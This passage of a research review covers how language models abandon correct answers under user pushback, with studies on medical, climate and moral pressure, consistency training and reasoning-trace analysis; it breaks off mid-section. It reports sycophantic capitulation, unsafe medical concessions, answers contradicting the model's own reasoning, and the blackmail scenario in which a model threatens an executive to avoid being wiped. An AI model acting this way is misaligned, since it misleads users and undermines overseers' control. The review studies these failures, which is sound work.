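Single questions also fix the facts and the options. Chandak and colleagues wrote their cases so that the decision could not wait and no compromise was available. A real agent might order another test or ask the parents what they fear most. A new fact could remove the instability by settling a close case, but looking for facts could also add instability if two runs look for different ones.

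In the studies of single questions, researchers chose whether the model read about the chance of success or the chance of failure, but an agent can also introduce this framing itself. An agent that reads a long medical file may summarise the prognosis in its notes and rely on them for the rest of the task. If one run records "60% recover" and another records "40% do not", the two runs may give different recommendations from the same file. Standardising the user's message would not prevent this, because the difference arises in the agent's notes.

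## Conversations in which the user challenges the answer

In the studies so far, researchers decided in advance everything the model read before choosing. In a real conversation, the user can also react to the choice. A nurse who receives a recommendation to start antibiotics may reply that it seems wrong, that a senior doctor disagrees, or that the patient should wait. Because some of these replies are good reasons to reconsider and others are hardly reasons at all, a count of changed answers means little without a standard for how much each reply should influence the model.

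### How far an objection should move a model

Bayes' rule provides a standard for how a model should respond to an objection. Suppose a model is 90% sure of each of its answers, and about 90% of them are right. Users object to 60% of the wrong answers and 30% of the right ones, so an objection is twice as likely when the answer is wrong. Out of 100 answers, users would object to 27 of the 90 right ones and 6 of the 10 wrong ones. Of the 33 answers that draw an objection, 27 are right, or 82%. After an objection, the model should therefore lower its confidence from 90% to 82% and keep its answer.

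In general, if the model's confidence is p, and an objection is L times as likely when the answer is wrong as when it is right, the new confidence is

p / (p + (1 − p)L)

With two possible answers, the model should switch when this falls below 50%, which happens when L is greater than p/(1 − p).

| Confidence before the objection | Confidence after an objection with L = 2 | L needed to justify switching |
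|---|---|---|
| 60% | 43% | more than 1.5 |
| 75% | 60% | more than 3 |
| 90% | 82% | more than 9 |
| 99% | 98% | more than 99 |

A specialist who objects to 80% of wrong answers and only 5% of right ones has an L of 16. The objection should lower the model's confidence from 90% to 36%, so switching would be reasonable even if the specialist gave no explanation. A new test result can have a far higher L.

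Repeating an objection adds very little evidence, because someone who has objected once is likely to object again whether or not the answer is right. A model that wrongly treated each repetition as new evidence with an L of 2, which halves the odds that its answer is right, would fall from 90% confidence to 53% after three objections and to 36% after four.

When a question has many possible answers, an objection that names no alternative is an even weaker reason to switch. Suppose a model assigns a probability of 60% to one answer and 5% to each of eight others. After an objection with an L of 2, the first answer drops to 43% and each of the others rises to about 7%, so the original answer is still by far the best guess.

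A decision may also rightly change even when the belief behind it is still the most likely one. If the drug for the feverish patient has serious side effects, a doctor might give it only when at least 85% sure that the infection is bacterial. If the doctor's confidence then fell from 90% to 82%, the decision would change from treating to waiting.

### Longer conversations as a stand-in for agents

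*Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (Jittham, August 2026) tested whether the extra rounds of feedback typical of agents make models give in more often. Six models, including GPT-4.1, o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, judged whether each of 200 hotel reviews, half of them invented, was genuine.

In the plain version, the model read a review and answered once. In the others, the user then asked "Are you sure? Please reconsider your answer.", contradicted the model and asked it to reconsider, or had it list three reasons for and three against its judgment before deciding. The models had no tools, plans or files, so the study is only indirect evidence about how a working agent responds to a challenge.

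Asking "Are you sure?" changed 4% to 11% of answers, depending on the model, and contradicting the answer changed 15.5% to 34%. Contradiction changed a right answer to a wrong one in 13% to 27.5% of all trials. Among answers that were initially right, the share was higher, between 23% and 53%, because many first answers were wrong.

The user in Jittham always took the opposite side from the model, so the user's claims, which Jittham describes as false, were true whenever the model had been wrong. When challenged, models corrected between 6% and 25% of their wrong answers. o3 abandoned right and wrong answers at the same rate, 24.5%, as would be expected if it yielded regardless of whether its answer was right.

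The changes are less damning because the task is hard. People can barely tell these reviews apart, and the models' first answers were right only 51.5% to 73.5% of the time. A model that gives its answer a 60% chance of being right should switch after an objection with an L above 1.5. The objections in this experiment carried no information because they followed every answer, but a model can't detect that from a single conversation.

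Some published figures are also inconsistent. If models switched from right to wrong in 19.4% of trials and from wrong to right in 6%, their accuracy should have fallen by about 13 percentage points, but the reported average fall is 6.3 points. GPT-4.1 first called 92.5% of the reviews genuine, so at most 7.5% could change from "invented" to "genuine". If contradiction changed 15.5% of its answers, the share it called genuine must have fallen, but Jittham reports a rise to 96.5%. The exact rates are therefore unreliable, though in all six models contradiction changed more answers than a neutral question did.

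The 4% to 11% for "Are you sure?" also needs to be compared with how often answers change when the user simply asks again, since some might have changed anyway. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026), a review of how researchers test pushback, lists several earlier studies that lacked a comparison without pressure, including one that tried five different objections on ten models.

### Disagreement and the answer the user names

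A user who replies "I think you're wrong, it's Canberra" is both disagreeing and supplying a different answer. *Not One Belief* (Tran, 2026) separated the two. Several small open models answered short trivia questions, and the user then sent one of several messages while the original question and answer stayed the same. The main results come from Qwen2.5-7B, which initially answered 119 of 200 questions correctly and 81 incorrectly.

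| The user's second message | Right answers lost (of 119) | Wrong answers corrected (of 81) |
|---|---|---|
| Asks for the answer again | 5 | 0 |
| Agrees with the model | 8 | 2 |
| Says only that the answer is wrong | 71 | 12 |
| States a wrong answer | 77 | 1 |
| Disagrees and states a wrong answer | 30 | 0 |
| States the right answer | 10 | 57 |
| Disagrees and states the right answer | 15 | 65 |

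Tran concludes that the answer a user names has almost all of the effect and the disagreement almost none. This holds for corrections, where stating the right answer without disagreeing fixed 57 mistakes and adding disagreement raised the number only to 65. The pattern recurred in other models and on other sets of questions, where supplying the right answer always corrected at least four times as many mistakes as asking again.

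The losses fit the conclusion less well. The model lost 60% of its right answers when the user said "I think that's wrong", nearly as many as when the user only stated a wrong answer, but just 4% when the question was asked again. Disagreement alone can therefore be enough to make the model drop its answer, although an answer named by the user determines which one it switches to. Trivia questions have many possible answers, so an objection that favours none of them should rarely change the model's choice. Qwen2.5-7B is also small and dated, so the rates are limited evidence about leading models.

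Oddly, a wrong answer lowered the model's accuracy more when the user simply stated it than when the user also disagreed. Newer models behave similarly with images. In *Talked Out of the Truth*, Islam, Okuyama and colleagues (2026) asked five models about clock faces, pathology slides, mathematical figures and photographs that invite stereotypes. They kept the questions each model answered correctly, then had a user push for a particular wrong answer. The user stated it flatly, called it a belief, expressed strong conviction, claimed authority or said other people agreed.

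The table shows how often models switched to the user's wrong answer. In the last column, the user applied the same pressure with the original question, before the model had answered.

| Model | Flat statement | Strong conviction | Claimed authority | Average of all five | Average when pressure came with the question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.2 | 31.3% | 1.7% | 1.0% | 10.8% | 36.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 40.3% | 9.1% | 26.0% | 23.6% | 17.0% |
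| GPT-5.4 Mini | 68.1% | 23.9% | 47.0% | 44.0% | 43.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 60.4% | 42.1% | 42.8% | 51.2% | 40.1% |
| Mistral Small 4 | 58.4% | 42.1% | 57.0% | 54.5% | 59.6% |

Every model except Mistral Small 4 switched its answer most often when the user replied with a flat statement. This may be because a flat statement resembles a correction from someone who has looked up the answer, while "I'm completely certain" marks the claim as an opinion. Mistral Small 4 switched most often when told that other people agreed with the user. The models sometimes switched even though their written reasoning still supported the right answer.

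Grok 4.2 was much less likely to give in when the user objected after it had answered than when the user's opinion was in the first prompt, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash were more likely to. Testing a model with the user's opinion in the first prompt is therefore a poor substitute for testing it with a later objection. Many studies of sycophancy only put the opinion in the first prompt.

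### Reasons, good and bad

A user who adds a reason gives the model something to check. Avena, Bet and Busoni (2026), in *How Reliable Are LLMs When It Comes to Playing Dice?*, studied how much the quality of the reason matters. They gave eight models, each with and without step-by-step reasoning, probability problems whose intuitive answers are wrong. After the problem, the prompt offered the user's own "take" in one of three forms:

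- A wrong answer with no explanation lowered accuracy by 11% on average.
- The same answer with a flawed explanation written by the researchers lowered it by 7%.
- A wrong solution that another model had actually produced lowered it by 34%.

These drops are relative, so a 34% drop from the models' average accuracy without suggestions, 59%, would leave about 39%. Including an explanation did not make a suggestion more persuasive, since suggestions with the researchers' flawed explanations lowered accuracy slightly less than bare answers did. The plausibility of the error seems to have mattered instead. For each problem, the researchers used the wrong solution from the best-performing model that had failed on it, which selected errors that can mislead capable models.

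The wrong answers also differed between the conditions, so the 34% may reflect more tempting answers as well as better-written arguments. Such a fall is harder to call sycophancy than a reversal after "I don't think so", because a reader who cannot find the flaw in an argument has some reason to believe its conclusion. The models failed to find the flaw, and step-by-step reasoning did not clearly help them avoid this.

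The effect of invented evidence depends on when it is presented. *Seeing Through the Forgery Is Not Enough* (2026) describes an earlier study of medical conversations that tested fabricated sources. The sources made models more likely to agree with a false claim when they came with the question, but less likely when they came after the model had answered. This may be because a model that has already worked out an answer has more to compare the sources with.

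### Climate facts under pressure

In November 2026, UNESCO and University College London published a report on how reliably AI models explain climate change. Das (2026) writes in *AI models abandon climate facts at the first sign of user push-back* that it covered up to 33 models, nine datasets and 656 questions about climate policy. In one part of the study, researchers challenged correct answers from 15 models. They first simply disagreed, then claimed expertise and finally presented fabricated evidence.

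Accuracy fell by 31 to 35 percentage points. Global Issues' *AI gets climate science right* (2026) reports that every model gave way on some answers, and that about eight in ten of the answers that changed did so at the first disagreement. If few models later changed back, the first objection alone lowered accuracy by roughly 25 to 28 points. The eight-in-ten figure is a share of the answers that changed, not of all the answers that users challenged. A fall of about a third implies that most correct answers stayed correct through all three stages.

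The figures also do not show that simple disagreement is more persuasive than fabricated evidence, because disagreement always came first. It changed the answers that any pressure would have changed and left the firmest ones for the later stages. To compare their strength, researchers would need to vary the order or use each kind of pressure in a separate conversation.

Press accounts differ on how many of the models gave in. Heath (2026), in *AI models are easy to pressure into giving false climate information*, writes that every model eventually confirmed false statements, such as that carbon dioxide is not the main driver of climate change. Global Issues reports that only some models could be pushed that far, which is easier to reconcile with the average fall in accuracy.

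*Beyond the Sycophancy Score* (2026) found that models were much firmer on some questions. The study tested eight models on 200 items, applying 13 kinds of pressure in four-turn conversations, and graded 103,939 replies. Models gave up what the paper calls anchored facts only 1.3% of the time. On logic puzzles, they adopted the user's wrong answer more often when disproving it took more clues.

The researchers measured how much worse they could predict the replies when they ignored one factor at a time. Leaving out the task lowered a measure of fit by 0.485, leaving out the model's family lowered it by 0.139, and leaving out the kind of pressure lowered it by only 0.009. The kind of pressure mattered much more in Islam and colleagues' image tests, probably because this study's tasks covered a wider range, from facts that models almost never back down on to puzzles that they cannot solve.

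Most of the concessions on hard items came from models that couldn't reliably solve them. This roughly fits the Bayesian standard, since a model that is unsure of its answer needs only a weak reason to change it. The climate results are harder to justify if the models abandoned well-established facts they had just explained correctly. However, a single average for the climate test could combine almost no reversals on famous facts with frequent reversals on obscure ones.

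Seven older models were all more susceptible to false claims about obscure topics, according to University of Arizona News' *Study* (2026), which summarises a paper in *Scientific Reports*. GPT-3.5 was the most likely to reaffirm misinformation after a user had repeated false statements, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the least likely. The researchers rated DeepSeek-R1 the most persuadable, but mostly because they could not reliably interpret its sarcastic answers, so that ranking may be an effect of the scoring.

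Some of the models accepted a false statement, rejected it and then accepted it again in the same conversation, so the decision the user acts on depends on when they stop asking. A flip rate based only on the final answer does not count these reversals.

GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 corrected all their errors when they got a second chance. This is encouraging only if the same prompt did not also cause them to change correct answers.

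People can test their own chatbot by challenging it on a few facts, and a current model may well keep its answers. Such informal tests prove little because they are so small. A model that keeps all eight of its correct answers when challenged could still have a true rate of abandoning correct answers as high as 31%. People also tend to choose famous facts, and models are least likely to change their answers about those.

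### Patients who press for a different diagnosis

In *The Patient Is Always Right?* (2026), models acted as clinicians while a patient pressed for a wrong diagnosis over three turns. The models switched their leading diagnosis to the patient's in 23.2% of cases overall, and in 32.1% when it closely resembled the correct one. Most changes came after the first pushback. Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna resisted the pressure best.

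A model can reasonably shift somewhat more when the patient suggests a diagnosis similar to its own. If it gives one disease a 60% probability and a close alternative 30%, a remark that favours the alternative by more than two to one is enough to reverse their order. If the alternative starts at 2%, the remark would have to favour it by more than 30 to one. But a patient's unexplained conviction seldom favours one of two similar diseases even by two to one, unless it reflects a symptom the patient hasn't mentioned, so a good clinician would ask the reason for it.

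*Why LLMs Give In* (2026) measured how the user's claimed profession affects medical sycophancy. In multi-turn conversations, a user who claimed to be a physician multiplied the odds of the model giving in by 2.62, compared with a layperson. Claiming to be a medical student multiplied the odds by 2.19, and claiming to be a nurse by 1.23. If a model gave in to laypeople 5% of the time, a factor of 2.62 would mean it gave in to claimed physicians about 12% of the time.

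A physician's objection is better evidence than a layperson's, so some deference is justified. But the models did not seem to judge expertise very well, because a student's objection had nearly as much effect as a physician's, and a practising nurse's had little more than a layperson's. The models also could not check who the user was, so anyone could claim to be a physician to sway them.

Whether a model gave in depended more on the question than on the model. The odds of giving in were 16 times as high for a question one standard deviation above average in sycophancy as for an average question, and 5.6 times as high for a model one standard deviation above average as for an average model. A hospital therefore can't rely on a single published rate for a model and needs to test the kinds of question its own patients ask. Models gave in less often when their instructions included the verified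 answer. Without it, the odds of giving in were 2.3 times as high in conversations of several turns and 4.9 times as high when the pressure came in a single message.

Some failures appear only after several rounds. *MedPRESS* (2026) starts with a patient's unsafe belief, then adds appeals to personal experience and to friends and family, a citation of outside material, and a direct challenge. In one case, the patient was taking two products that both contain acetaminophen, a painkiller that damages the liver in overdose. GPT-OSS-120B gave safe advice for three turns and then agreed to something unsafe, even with a prompt meant to prevent sycophancy. A test that ended after one objection would have missed this failure.

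A patient's wishes are relevant to a treatment recommendation but not to a diagnosis. "I don't believe I have pneumonia" is weak evidence about the patient's lungs, but "I don't want to spend my last months in hospital" may be a good reason to change the treatment. A model could therefore yield too easily when a patient disputes a diagnosis and too little when a patient states a preference. When Chandak and colleagues reversed the values in their clinical dilemmas, the models kept their original recommendation in about 77% of runs. How often a model changes its recommendations is hard to judge unless researchers report whether the patient's later messages expressed a preference or only disputed the facts.

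### Moral disputes and unethical requests

Users can influence a model's moral judgments without challenging them. In *ELEPHANT*, Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2025) presented models with disputes from each person's viewpoint. In nearly half of cases, the models told each person that they had not been wrong. The researchers call this social sycophancy, which means protecting the user's self-image when a question has no agreed answer.

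Clearing both people is consistent only if neither did anything wrong. The accounts may also differ in small ways that justify different advice, as van Nuenen and Sachdeva's retellings sometimes changed how responsible a person seemed. Neither explanation is likely to account for so many cases in which one person had plainly wronged the other. If both members of a couple ask the same chatbot about a quarrel, each could become more certain of being right. Neither would notice any instability, because each receives one clear answer.

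A test that reruns or rewords one person's account can easily miss this kind of inconsistency, because the verdict can be perfectly stable for each narrator and still depend on who is asking. To detect it, researchers have to compare the verdicts on the two accounts.

*SPINE* (2026) applied longer pressure to several kinds of position, including objections to unethical requests. It first checked whether the model took the correct position without pressure, so that ignorance would not be counted as collapse. It then kept pressing and measured the collapse rate every five turns. This rate rose with the number of turns for every model. Among the commercial models, GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5 had the lowest overall rates.

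The collapse rate rises partly because it includes every conversation that has collapsed so far, and small risks add up over many turns. Models that resisted pressure better were also more likely to return to the correct position after partly giving in, but a count of first collapses leaves out these recoveries.

The researchers suggest that models better resist pressure to endorse stereotypes because developers train them directly to refuse such requests. Developers have no equivalent training for defending a correct fact against someone who keeps arguing. *Beyond the Sycophancy Score* likewise found that trained safeguards were one of the main influences on whether a model conceded. A model's firmness on a forbidden subject may therefore reveal little about how it would defend an ordinary judgment, such as whether a manager should tell a customer about a mistake.

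### Training models to answer alike with and without pressure

Sycophancy partly comes from training, because people who rate answers tend to prefer those that agree with them. According to Jittham, OpenAI withdrew a version of GPT-4o in April 2025 after users complained that it agreed with them too readily. Developers can try to remove sycophancy later, whichever stage of training produced it.

One approach is consistency training, which rewards a model for giving the same answer to related prompts. In an example from *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026), one prompt asks for the greatest common divisor of 56 and 21, which is 7, and the other includes a user's suggestion that it is 14. Training should make the model respond to the second prompt as it does to the first.

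Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, compared two versions of this idea. Bias-augmented consistency training, which Chua and colleagues introduced in 2024, works on the text. The model answers the clean prompt, and developers then train it to produce that answer, y, when it reads a prompt x with the misleading addition. The training reduces the quantity

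−Σ log P(y | x)

where the sum covers all the altered prompts. This quantity is small when the model gives its original answer a high probability in spite of the pressure. Developers do not need to write any answers themselves, and they can produce new training examples whenever the model changes.

Activation consistency training instead adjusts the model so that its internal calculations while reading the altered prompt match those for the clean one. According to *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching* (2026), Irpan and colleagues found that both methods reduced sycophancy by similar amounts. Training on the text protected better against jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get around a model's refusals. Training on the internal calculations had almost no effect on how often the model refused harmless requests.

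A later version, in *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (2026), uses a teacher model that is given a multiple-choice question alone and a student model that is given the same question with a user's argument for a wrong option. "On-policy" means that the student learns from answers it generates itself, so its training covers the mistakes it makes.

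These examples contain the user's suggestion in the first prompt. Islam and colleagues found that some models gave in more after they had committed to an answer and others gave in less, so the benefit may not always carry over to later objections. A developer who wants a model to withstand challenges would need to test it in conversations where the challenge comes after the model has answered.

Consistency training also does not correct wrong answers, because it teaches the model to repeat whatever it answered without pressure. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* argues that the method can strengthen a model's existing bad behaviour. Similarly, a model that gives poor medical advice in response to a neutral question would learn to give the same advice to a patient who rightly doubts it.

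Simply telling a model to ignore the user's opinion can also make it withhold correct answers. *Evaluating Sycophancy in Chinese Large Language Models on Factual Questions* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested versions of Qwen, DeepSeek and Doubao on 12,165 yes-or-no questions, with "uncertain" also allowed as an answer. A user's false belief in the prompt lowered accuracy by up to 5.2 percentage points. An instruction to judge independently raised Qwen's accuracy by up to 7.2 points but did not help the other two models. In some settings, models given this instruction avoided agreeing with the user by replacing right answers with "uncertain".

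The average effect was small, but many individual answers changed. Without reasoning, DeepSeek changed 12.1% of its right answers to wrong ones and 18.4% to "uncertain" when the user stated a false belief. If it had started with 60% of answers right, those changes alone would have lowered its accuracy by about 18 points. Accuracy fell by 5.2 points at most, so the model must also have changed many other answers to right ones. Because the user's false belief could not have supplied those right answers, some of the changes in both directions were probably due to chance or to the model committing to an answer more often.

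### When firmness becomes stubbornness

A model that never changes its answer avoids sycophancy, but users cannot correct its mistakes. If developers train a model only on examples where the user's suggestion is misleading, the easiest behavior for it to learn is to ignore all suggestions.

In Tran's tests, Qwen2.5-7B was right 59.5% of the time at first. Its accuracy fell to 44.5% when the user disagreed and named a wrong answer, and rose to 84.5% when the user disagreed and named the right one. A model that never changed its answers would stay at 59.5% in both cases. It would be less accurate than Qwen2.5-7B if users who challenged it named the right answer more than about 38% of the time. Many real users could exceed this rate, since people mostly object when they know something.

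Asking again also rarely corrects mistakes. Of the 81 questions that Qwen2.5-7B got wrong, repeated requests had corrected only two by the fifth turn, and starting a new conversation corrected none. When Tran let the model abstain, it abstained on 94% of the questions it had got wrong but also on 62% of those it had got right. A user who sees the same answer five times may take the repetition as evidence that the answer is correct, but it shows only that the model is consistent.

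Models did not always correct their mistakes when given good evidence either. Tran gave four models a sentence from a relevant document after they had repeated a mistake. If the sentence contained the right answer, the models corrected 67% to 76% of their mistakes. If it did not, they corrected at most 12%. Sentences without the answer also led the models to abandon 22% to 70% of their correct answers.

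A model can hold to its right answers and still accept corrections, as Phi-4 did on the trivia questions. It gave up only 8 of about 140 right answers when a user pressed a wrong alternative, and it corrected 50 of about 60 mistakes when the user supplied the right answer. The user's wording was the same in both cases, so the difference must have come from the model's own knowledge of the answers.

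Training could aim for this pattern by including both kinds of conversation. The target would be the original answer, perhaps with slightly less confidence, when the user only expresses doubt, and a revised answer when the user supplies a new test result or points out a real error in a calculation. Developers would have to know which challenges are sound, which consistency training avoids by using the model's first answer as the target. For moral and medical recommendations, where even experts disagree about the right answer, developers would also have to decide which of a user's reasons should count.

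## Reasoning traces, activations and training checkpoints

When a user objects and a model replaces a right answer with a wrong one, its reasoning may have changed too, or may still support the right answer. The new answer alone does not show which, so researchers examine the model's reasoning traces and its activations, which are the numbers a network computes between reading a prompt and scoring the next token. They also compare checkpoints, which are versions of the model saved at successive stages of training.

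### Testing whether a stated reason matters

A trace usually contains reasons for the decision, but the model might have decided the same way without writing them. Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Thought Branches* by resampling from the middle of a trace. They kept the text up to a chosen sentence, let the model write the rest many times, and counted the decisions. Suppose half of the continuations recommend antibiotics when they start just before the sentence that mentions the patient's drug allergy, and a fifth do when they start just after it. Mentioning the allergy would then have lowered the rate by 30 percentage points in that trace. Rerunning the whole prompt would not show which sentence changed the rate.

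The main case was a blackmail scenario from earlier Anthropic research. The model plays Alex, an AI assistant that handles a firm's email. Alex learns from the messages that Kyle, the new technology chief, will wipe it at 5 p.m. and is having an affair. The researchers used four open reasoning models: DeepSeek-R1, a Nemotron model based on Llama, and two Qwen models. For each model, they collected 20 traces that ended in blackmail, then generated 100 continuations for every sentence.

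To measure a sentence's importance, they compared the outcomes when the trace contained the sentence with the outcomes when the model wrote something different in its place. There were six possible outcomes, from accepting the shutdown to explicit blackmail. The measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

D = Σ p′(a) log(p′(a) / p(a))

where p(a) is the share of continuations with outcome a when the sentence is present, and p′(a) is the share without it. D is zero if the sentence makes no difference. Because models often write a deleted idea again a few lines later, a stricter version of the measure uses only continuations in which the idea never returns.

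Sentences about self-preservation, such as "My primary goal is survival", scored only about 0.001 to 0.003 on the stricter measure. With natural logarithms, a divergence of 0.003 means the rate of blackmail differed by at most about 4 percentage points. These sentences were also the easiest to remove, disappearing for good after about one to four attempts. Sentences that formed a plan, such as a threatening email to Kyle, had more effect. The simpler measure had given all kinds of sentence similar scores.

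The experiment suggests that the model's written statement that it wanted to survive did little to produce its decision to blackmail Kyle, though a reader of these traces would naturally take it as the reason. The threat of being wiped could still have influenced the decision, because the emails announcing it stayed in the prompt after the statement was gone. Macar and colleagues call the result a null finding and warn that a motive could act inside the network without appearing in the text.

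The same study found that pasting handwritten doubts or ethical objections into a trace barely changed the rate of blackmail. Sentences with similar meanings that the model had generated at that point in the trace had much larger effects, in some cases eliminating blackmail. Studies that rely on handwritten edits may therefore underestimate how much a trace influences the decision.

### How a hint or a name changes the trace

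A cue can alter a decision through the reasoning trace even if the cue doesn't appear in the trace. Macar and colleagues gave multiple-choice questions to a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, with a hint that a professor favoured a particular wrong answer. They chose 40 questions on which the hint worked and, for each, picked a trace that ended in the hinted answer with no mention of the professor. They then put the opening sentences of that trace into a prompt without the hint and let the model continue.

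The more sentences Macar and colleagues moved, the more often the model gave the hinted answer. The increase was usually gradual, with no single sentence responsible. The word "Wait", which often introduces a second look, also appeared 30% less often in hinted traces. They describe this as nudged reasoning, in which the hint biases many small choices about what to recall and whether to backtrack.

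They found a similar pattern when Qwen3-8B decided whether to interview job candidates. They kept each résumé the same but changed the name to suggest a different sex and ethnicity. When names suggesting Black women were compared with those suggesting White men, differences in which sentences appeared in the traces accounted for an average of 77.5% of the name's effect. That estimate comes from a regression, and the link was statistically significant for only five of the eight résumés. The result still suggests how an irrelevant change of name can alter a decision. The model might bring up overqualification more often under one name than another, and each trace would look reasonable on its own.

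### Decisions that form before the trace ends

A simple classifier trained on activations can sometimes predict whether a tool will be called before the model has written any reasoning (Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues, 2026, *Therefore I am. I Think*). When the researchers altered the activations to favour the other choice, the decision flipped in 7% to 79% of cases, depending on the model and benchmark, and the model often justified the new choice in its reasoning.

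Other decisions form partway through the reasoning. In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) estimated a model's current answer after each reasoning step. The answer typically changed several times and then settled abruptly, often in one step and well before the trace ended. Later steps left the answer's probability unchanged, and they could cut traces by up to 55% with almost no loss of performance. A long final argument for an answer may therefore have had no influence on it.

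However, early activations cannot explain why two runs of the same prompt end differently. Apart from rounding differences, the activations are identical in both runs until the decoder picks a different token. A classifier that uses them can detect that a prompt makes one decision more likely, but it can't predict which of the two runs will end in a different decision. That difference has to arise in the sampled text, which researchers can study by resampling from the middle of a trace.

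### Right reasoning, wrong answer

A trace can also reach the right conclusion just before the model gives the wrong answer. In *The Chain Holds, the Answer Folds*, Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026) asked three open models questions and then challenged each answer eight times without offering new evidence. The challenges included "Are you sure?", an appeal to what most people think, a claim of expertise, an insult and two suggestions of a wrong answer.

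On a question about where tonsillar tissue is commonly found, Qwen3-32B correctly chose option C, a location between two folds of the throat. After a single "Are you sure?", it worked through the options again in its reasoning trace and concluded that the answer was C, but then gave the user D, all of the listed sites.

Li and colleagues use the term "unfaithful capitulation" for cases where the trace still reaches the right answer but the model gives a wrong one. In a faithful collapse, the trace turns wrong as well. To tell the two apart, they gave each trace back to Qwen3-32B without the question or the correct answer and had it report which option the trace had reached. The main statistic covers the first turn on which a right answer became wrong.

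About half of Qwen3-32B's first flips were unfaithful capitulations with reasoning on, compared with 13% to 15% with reasoning off. The researchers conclude that reasoning creates the gap between trace and answer, but this is only part of the explanation, because reasoning also made flips much rarer. The last two columns below show the products of the published rates, assuming the flip rates cover questions the model first answered correctly.

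| Question set and mode | Answers that flipped | Flips with the trace still right | Unfaithful capitulation, share of questions | Other flips, share of questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge, reasoning on | 12.0% | 50.7% | 6.1% | 5.9% |
| General knowledge, reasoning off | 30.1% | 12.8% | 3.9% | 26.2% |
| MMLU-Pro, reasoning on | 17.5% | 50.0% | 8.8% | 8.8% |
| MMLU-Pro, reasoning off | 37.1% | 14.6% | 5.4% | 31.7% |

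Reasoning raised unfaithful capitulation by only 2 to 3 percentage points, but it cut other flips by more than 20 points. Most of these other flips were faithful collapses, though some of their traces may have reached no clear conclusion. The share of flips with a correct trace rose mainly because reasoning prevented so many other flips.

A flip rate can't distinguish the two failures because it measures only changes in the answer. Two models could each flip on 12% of questions, one because objections introduce errors into its reasoning and the other because it fails to report a conclusion it has reached. The first would need to reason better under pressure, while the second would need to give answers that match the conclusions in its trace.

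Li and colleagues tried to fix the second problem by having the model rewrite its answer to match the trace, but this harmed more answers than it corrected. On the general knowledge questions, it harmed 56% of the answers it was applied to and corrected 13%. The researchers think this is because a trace written under pressure discusses the user's wrong option as well as the right one.

They also measured the probability the model gave each answer letter immediately after the trace. In 84% of the unfaithful capitulations they examined, the right letter was the most probable, with an average probability of 0.82. They suggest that the user's wrong letter then leads the model to the wrong answer in its full reply. Chance may also contribute. If the decoder samples its answers, it will choose a different letter 18% of the time when the right one has a probability of 0.82, and the researchers selected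 turns on which the answer was wrong. Repeating each turn several times would show how many of these failures persist.

The labels seem fairly reliable, even though Qwen3-32B was judging its own traces. GPT-4o read 100 of the traces labelled as unfaithful capitulations and named the same option as Qwen in 86, found no clear conclusion in 13 and disagreed on one. The results for other models are based on few flips. GPT-OSS-20B, which also writes a separate trace, resembled Qwen on MMLU-Pro, with 53% of 17 flips. The researchers had Gemma-4-31B reason in its visible reply, and its results were close to Qwen's with reasoning off.

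### When capitulation appears in training

Developers build a chat model in stages. A base model learns only to continue text. Supervised fine-tuning then trains it on examples of good replies, and preference optimisation trains it towards replies that people or other models prefer. Earlier studies disagreed about which stage produces sycophancy. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 checkpoints from five families of models with 7 to 8 billion parameters.

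Their method separates how firmly a model favours its answer from how strongly a user's claim moves it. Firmness is the answer's lead, meaning its log-probability minus that of the option the user names. The push is how much the claim reduces this lead. The model can switch to the user's option only if the push is at least as large as the lead. A push of 1.5 overturns a lead of 1 but not a lead of 6, even though the model gives the claim the same weight in both cases.

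Post-training multiplied the typical lead by about 2 to 20 but usually changed accuracy by only a few points. As a result, when the user's claim came in the first prompt, the finished models changed fewer answers than their base models, even though the claim pushed them no less. A low flip rate can come from a larger lead alone, which preserves wrong answers as well as right ones.

Base models already gave more weight to a professor's claim than to an unreliable stranger's. The sentence "One of the listed options is B" also pushed them towards B, at least half as strongly as a professor's endorsement did, even though it is no evidence that B is right. Some apparent deference in other studies may therefore be a response to seeing the option named.

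The pattern was different when the researchers challenged a model's answer with "Are you sure? I don't think that's right." They sorted the questions into fifths by how firmly each model had held its answer. Base models mostly kept their right answers and almost never abandoned the firmest ones. The finished models abandoned more than half of their least firm answers and between 6% and 52% of their firmest. Jittham's hotel-review tests, which used a similar question, did not separate answers by firmness.

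This capitulation was already present after supervised fine-tuning, so a reward for pleasing people can't be its only source. In the Tülu-3 family, the fine-tuned checkpoint capitulated most and preference optimisation reduced the capitulation, while in the OLMo-2 family it grew at each later stage. The evidence for OLMo-2 is incomplete because its base model stopped answering with a letter after the challenge and couldn't be compared with the later checkpoints.

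Firmness mattered much less when the user named another answer. After the user said "I think the answer is B", OLMo-2 changed all of its firmest correct answers at every training stage after the base model, and the finished Mistral and Llama-3.1 models changed nearly all of theirs. Qwen2.5, by contrast, changed almost all of its least firm answers but only about a quarter of its firmest.

Yao and colleagues call the flat pattern compliance because the model drops firmly and loosely held answers equally often. Updating on evidence should depend on how confident the model was beforehand. By Bayes' rule, a weak objection can justify dropping a loosely held answer but not a firmly held one. Qwen2.5 came closer to updating, but it still dropped a quarter of the correct answers it was most confident in when given an opinion without reasons, which is too many.

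A rate near 100% could also mean that the model weighs its confidence but treats the user's opinion as strong enough to outweigh any lead. That would still be poor updating, since the user gave no reason for the opinion. Later training did not create the whole pattern of compliance, because Llama-3.1's base model already switched to the named answer about half the time, however firm its own answer was.

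### The search for a capitulation direction

Developers could detect or remove capitulation if it had a simple signature in a model's activations. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (Aamir and Bin Adil, 2026) looks for such a signature in eight Qwen and Llama models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. The models answered trivia questions and were then challenged with four kinds of pushback, each in five wordings.

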